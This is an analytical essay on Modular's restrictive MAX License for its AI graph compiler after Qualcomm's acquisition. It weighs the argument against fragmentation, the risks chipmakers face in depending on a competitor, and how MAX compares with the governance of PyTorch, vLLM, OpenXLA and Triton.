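Modular's main argument for the narrower licence is that incompatible versions would defeat the purpose of MAX. Suppose AMD and a start-up each publish a modified graph compiler. AMD adds an operation for its matrix hardware, and the start-up changes how kernels declare their inputs. A model that uses AMD's operation no longer compiles for the start-up's chip, and a kernel written for one compiler fails in the other. After a few years of such changes, developers would again need a separate software stack for each chip.

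In its October announcement, Modular supported this argument with a link to an essay about MLIR, the compiler toolkit that MAX uses. In *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?*, Lattner (2025) describes how he and four colleagues designed MLIR at Google to replace the many incompatible compilers in AI frameworks. Google then open-sourced MLIR and gave it to the LLVM Foundation, a nonprofit that handles legal matters but leaves technical decisions to the developers.

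Companies adopted MLIR quickly. Engineers led by Google added dialects for AI before the design had settled. Much of that work was for TensorFlow and XLA, so it suited PyTorch and generative AI poorly. Most of the early developers left Google, many for hardware companies, where former colleagues built competing proprietary products on the shared dialects. Lattner rated the AI dialects against seven goals, and they scored worst, three thumbs down, on avoiding fragmentation.

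The essay makes a good case for central control of a young project. Lattner's main lesson was that MLIR had grown too early. He also regretted that project leaders had no principled way to refuse contributions, and concluded that small teams are best at agreeing on a vision. Accordingly, Modular kept the graph compiler closed for years and then accepted only bug fixes at first.

MLIR's history is weak evidence for a restrictive licence, though. Lattner did not blame the licence for MLIR's problems, and he credited Google's open approach with much of its early success. The disputed dialects were in the official repository because the project had accepted them. An owner can prevent that under any licence by rejecting contributions, and Modular relies on this power for the Mojo compiler, which is under Apache 2.0.

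The MAX License would not have prevented the proprietary products that Lattner described either. It lets a chipmaker sell an incompatible graph compiler with secret changes. It does not let the chipmaker publish the source as an independent project, although that kind of divergence is the easiest to repair because Modular or a competitor could study the changes and adopt the good ones.

The restriction does keep a public fork from replacing the original, a risk that private versions don't pose. If AMD and Amazon backed a public fork with more engineers than Modular has, developers might move to it. Preventing this may help keep the platform together, and it plainly serves Modular's commercial interest. Modular wanted control before Qualcomm owned it. In a job advertisement from before the deal, *Head of Hardware Partnerships*, Modular said it wanted chipmakers to innovate freely on MAX and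 Mojo while it kept "platform control and economic participation".

CUDA may be a better precedent for Modular than MLIR. Lattner wrote that only NVIDIA had ever got this kind of software right, and he credited its success to tight integration and engineers who work directly with customers. NVIDIA controls CUDA completely, but CUDA only has to run on NVIDIA's chips, so NVIDIA does not need its competitors' trust.

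LLVM supports the other side. Its licence allows anyone to publish a rival version, and many companies maintain private ones. They still send most general improvements back, because reapplying a growing set of private changes to each new release takes a lot of work. Modular could also permit public forks and reserve the name MAX for versions that pass a compatibility test. Khronos, the industry consortium behind the graphics and computing standards Vulkan and OpenCL, restricts the use of its own names in this way.

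### The case against depending on a competitor

A chip sells better if popular models run well on it at launch, so the software team needs specifications and early hardware. Modular's job advertisement asked for someone who could build relationships with chipmakers long before any formal engineering work. Modular was an independent start-up until July 2026, but a chipmaker that shared its plans with the company now would be sharing them with a Qualcomm subsidiary. A confidentiality agreement and separate teams would reduce the risk to the chipmaker, but Modular mentioned neither in its August pledge on competing hardware.

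Modular could also favour Qualcomm without excluding anyone. It could assign its best engineers to Qualcomm's kernels, or give low priority to a fusion rule that matters to AMD. Since October, AMD has been able to fix such a rule in its own copy, but Modular could still refuse to adopt the fix.

How much this matters depends on the chipmaker. AMD has ROCm, its own open source software for GPUs, and its chips already run PyTorch and vLLM. If Modular neglected AMD, AMD would lose one option among several. A chip start-up with twenty software engineers might build its whole product on MAX because it can't afford anything else, and it would have no alternative if support declined.

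In August, Modular promised to keep "supporting and optimizing for" a broad range of hardware, including chips that compete directly with Qualcomm's. The October release fits that promise, as it improved speed on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Modular has not yet published the Qualcomm backends, so outsiders can inspect MAX's support for competitors' chips but not for Qualcomm's.

Qualcomm also has a good reason to keep the promise for now. It has few data-centre customers of its own, and developers would drop MAX if it stopped working well on NVIDIA GPUs. This incentive would weaken if Qualcomm came close to its $15 billion target and began competing with AMD for large orders. A new chip takes years to design and then stays in service for years, so a chipmaker choosing its software today also has to consider what Qualcomm's interests might be in 2030.

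Independent analysts reached similar conclusions in August, before Modular published the MAX License. In *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026), NAND Research took AMD's appearance on stage at Modular's conference as a sign that a direct competitor was willing to build on the platform, and thought Qualcomm had avoided the walled garden that many had feared. But it considered Modular's greatest weakness to be its dependence on a parent company whose neutrality other chipmakers had not had time to test.

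AMD was already a Modular partner before the acquisition, so its appearance is weaker evidence than it looks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in September 2025 that AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon had joined Modular as partners. A new commitment from one of them, such as AMD engineers maintaining the AMD backend, would be stronger evidence.

Peddie pointed out that the plan to open Mojo predated Qualcomm's offer, and he considered Qualcomm's spending on libraries and tools a more important test than the licence.

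### Pledges and enforceable rights

A chipmaker's lawyers would separate what Modular and Qualcomm have promised from what they could demand in court:

| Subject | Public statement | Enforceable right |
|---|---|---|
| Support for competing chips | Modular will continue to support and optimise for them | None, because the MAX License has no neutrality clause and no duty to provide updates |
| Kernel library and Mojo compiler | Modular calls both open source | Apache 2.0 rights to the published code, including public forks |
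| Graph compiler, runtime and published backends | Modular expects its licensing to "continue evolving" | Use and private modification of existing releases, as long as the user keeps to the terms |
| Influence on the platform | Alliance partners will have a "direct role" | None from the announcement |
| Future of the products | Qualcomm will invest more in Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud | None for outsiders |

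The Apache-licensed parts are a safeguard. If Modular dropped AMD, AMD could continue developing the kernels and the Mojo compiler in public, but it would still need a graph compiler. It would have to maintain a private version of the one in MAX, write a replacement, or connect the kernels to another framework.

A chipmaker that wants more than this can negotiate a contract that commits Modular to support its chip for a number of years. The contract could also set deadlines for fixing bugs and allow the chipmaker to publish its modified source if that support ended. Large companies have the bargaining power to get such terms, but the start-ups that need them most usually don't.

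### Who controls the competing projects

Chipmakers also depend on other companies' software when they use PyTorch, vLLM, Triton or OpenXLA, the project that develops Google's XLA compiler with outside partners. The licences of all four let a dissatisfied chipmaker publish and maintain its own version.

| Project | Who leads it | Main licence | Experience of chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Maintainers from several companies, many from Meta | BSD-style | AMD, Intel and others have added support for their chips |
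| vLLM | Its maintainers, within the PyTorch Foundation | Apache 2.0 | IBM and Huawei connect accelerators through plug-ins |
| OpenXLA | Mainly Google | Apache 2.0 | Amazon uses XLA in its software for Trainium |
| Triton | Mainly engineers at OpenAI | MIT | AMD's backend is in the main repository, Intel's in a separate one |
| MAX | Modular, a Qualcomm company | MAX License for the compiler and runtime | An engineering firm, HTEC, added support for Google's TPUs |

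Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation in 2022. Member companies, including competing chipmakers, sit on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board, while the maintainers decide technical questions. Meta's engineers kept much of their influence because they do much of the work, but Meta can no longer change PyTorch's direction on its own.

OpenXLA is the closest parallel to MAX, because Google leads it and also makes chips. Google keeps its low-level TPU compiler closed, much as Modular has so far kept the Qualcomm backends closed. Amazon still built on XLA for Trainium, its competitor to the TPU. This suggests that chipmakers will accept a competitor's compiler if it saves them enough work. But Amazon took a smaller risk than a MAX user would, because it could publish its own version of XLA if Google neglected its needs.

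OpenAI, which leads Triton, is mainly a buyer of chips, so it benefits when several makers compete for its orders. Influence can also come from adoption instead of ownership. maderix (2026), in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, notes that PyTorch's `torch.compile` uses Triton by default to generate kernels. A chipmaker that wants good support in PyTorch therefore has a strong reason to write a Triton backend, whoever leads the project.

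Open governance does not protect chipmakers from unwelcome technical decisions. For example, vLLM previously used `torch.compile` to optimise one description of each model for different hardware, but has moved to separate model code for particular chips. According to PyTorch, all the new frontier models vLLM added in the months before September 2026 have chip-specific code that does not use `torch.compile`.

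IBM's Spyre accelerator relies on PyTorch's compiler to capture a model's graph and translate it for the chip. Developers expected vLLM's shared layers to become incompatible with that compiler, which could have left Spyre without a way to run new models. Engineers from IBM, Meta and Hugging Face responded with the portable layers that came close to native speed on the H100.

IBM's engineers had to do some of that work themselves, and Spyre may still get new models later than NVIDIA's GPUs. But the engineers could work on it in public with engineers from other companies, and if the maintainers had refused the new layers, IBM could have published its own version of vLLM. If Modular refused a chipmaker's change to MAX, the chipmaker could keep the change only in private.

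### The planned alliance

Modular plans to address the question of control through an alliance programme. In August it said it was working towards one that would include hardware vendors, model providers, cloud companies and data-centre operators. Partners would help integrate MAX, optimise it for their platforms and shape its future. In October Modular still expected to launch the programme "in the next few months".

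The August announcement named no founding members and described no board, voting rules or fees. It did name two companies that Modular already works with, HTEC and d-Matrix. Modular presented HTEC's TPU port as an example of what partners could do, but HTEC is a contractor, and the account of the port does not mention Google. Sid Sheth, the founder of the AI chip start-up d-Matrix, praised the partnership and open standards, but d-Matrix's chips were not on the list of hardware that Modular announced that day.

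This is still an improvement for chipmakers, who used to approach Modular by leaving their details on a contact form, *Building hardware for AI?*, which said "We'll reach out when the time is right." Since October, they have been able to start from the published code without waiting for an answer.

Modular's website advertises the programme with the slogan "LLVM, but for AI". The comparison sets a high standard, because no single company owns LLVM and its licence allows independent forks. An alliance in which Modular kept the MAX License and made every final decision would be closer to a supplier's partner programme.

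Peddie wondered why Qualcomm had not handed the software to Khronos instead. Lattner's essay suggests why he might object. He compared the quarrels over MLIR to OpenCL, which Khronos manages, and said both had competing hardware vendors and no reference implementation. NAND Research compared Modular with oneAPI, a set of open specifications from a consortium called the UXL Foundation, and thought that Modular could move faster than a consortium but would depend on Qualcomm's investment and neutrality.

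Many arrangements are possible between design by committee and control by a single owner. Modular could, for example, keep its engineers in charge of the compiler's design while giving partners published rules for accepting backends, equal notice of interface changes, and a guarantee that the licence won't become stricter. It could also promise to release the graph compiler under Apache 2.0 if Qualcomm ever stopped supporting competing chips.

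QUALCOMM Incorporated, the parent company, owns the vast majority of the group's patents. According to its quarterly report, neither Qualcomm Technologies, the subsidiary that runs most of its engineering, nor any of Qualcomm Technologies' own subsidiaries has the authority to license them. If Modular is one of those subsidiaries, even a generous patent promise in the alliance's rules would not cover the parent company's patents unless the parent signed it too.
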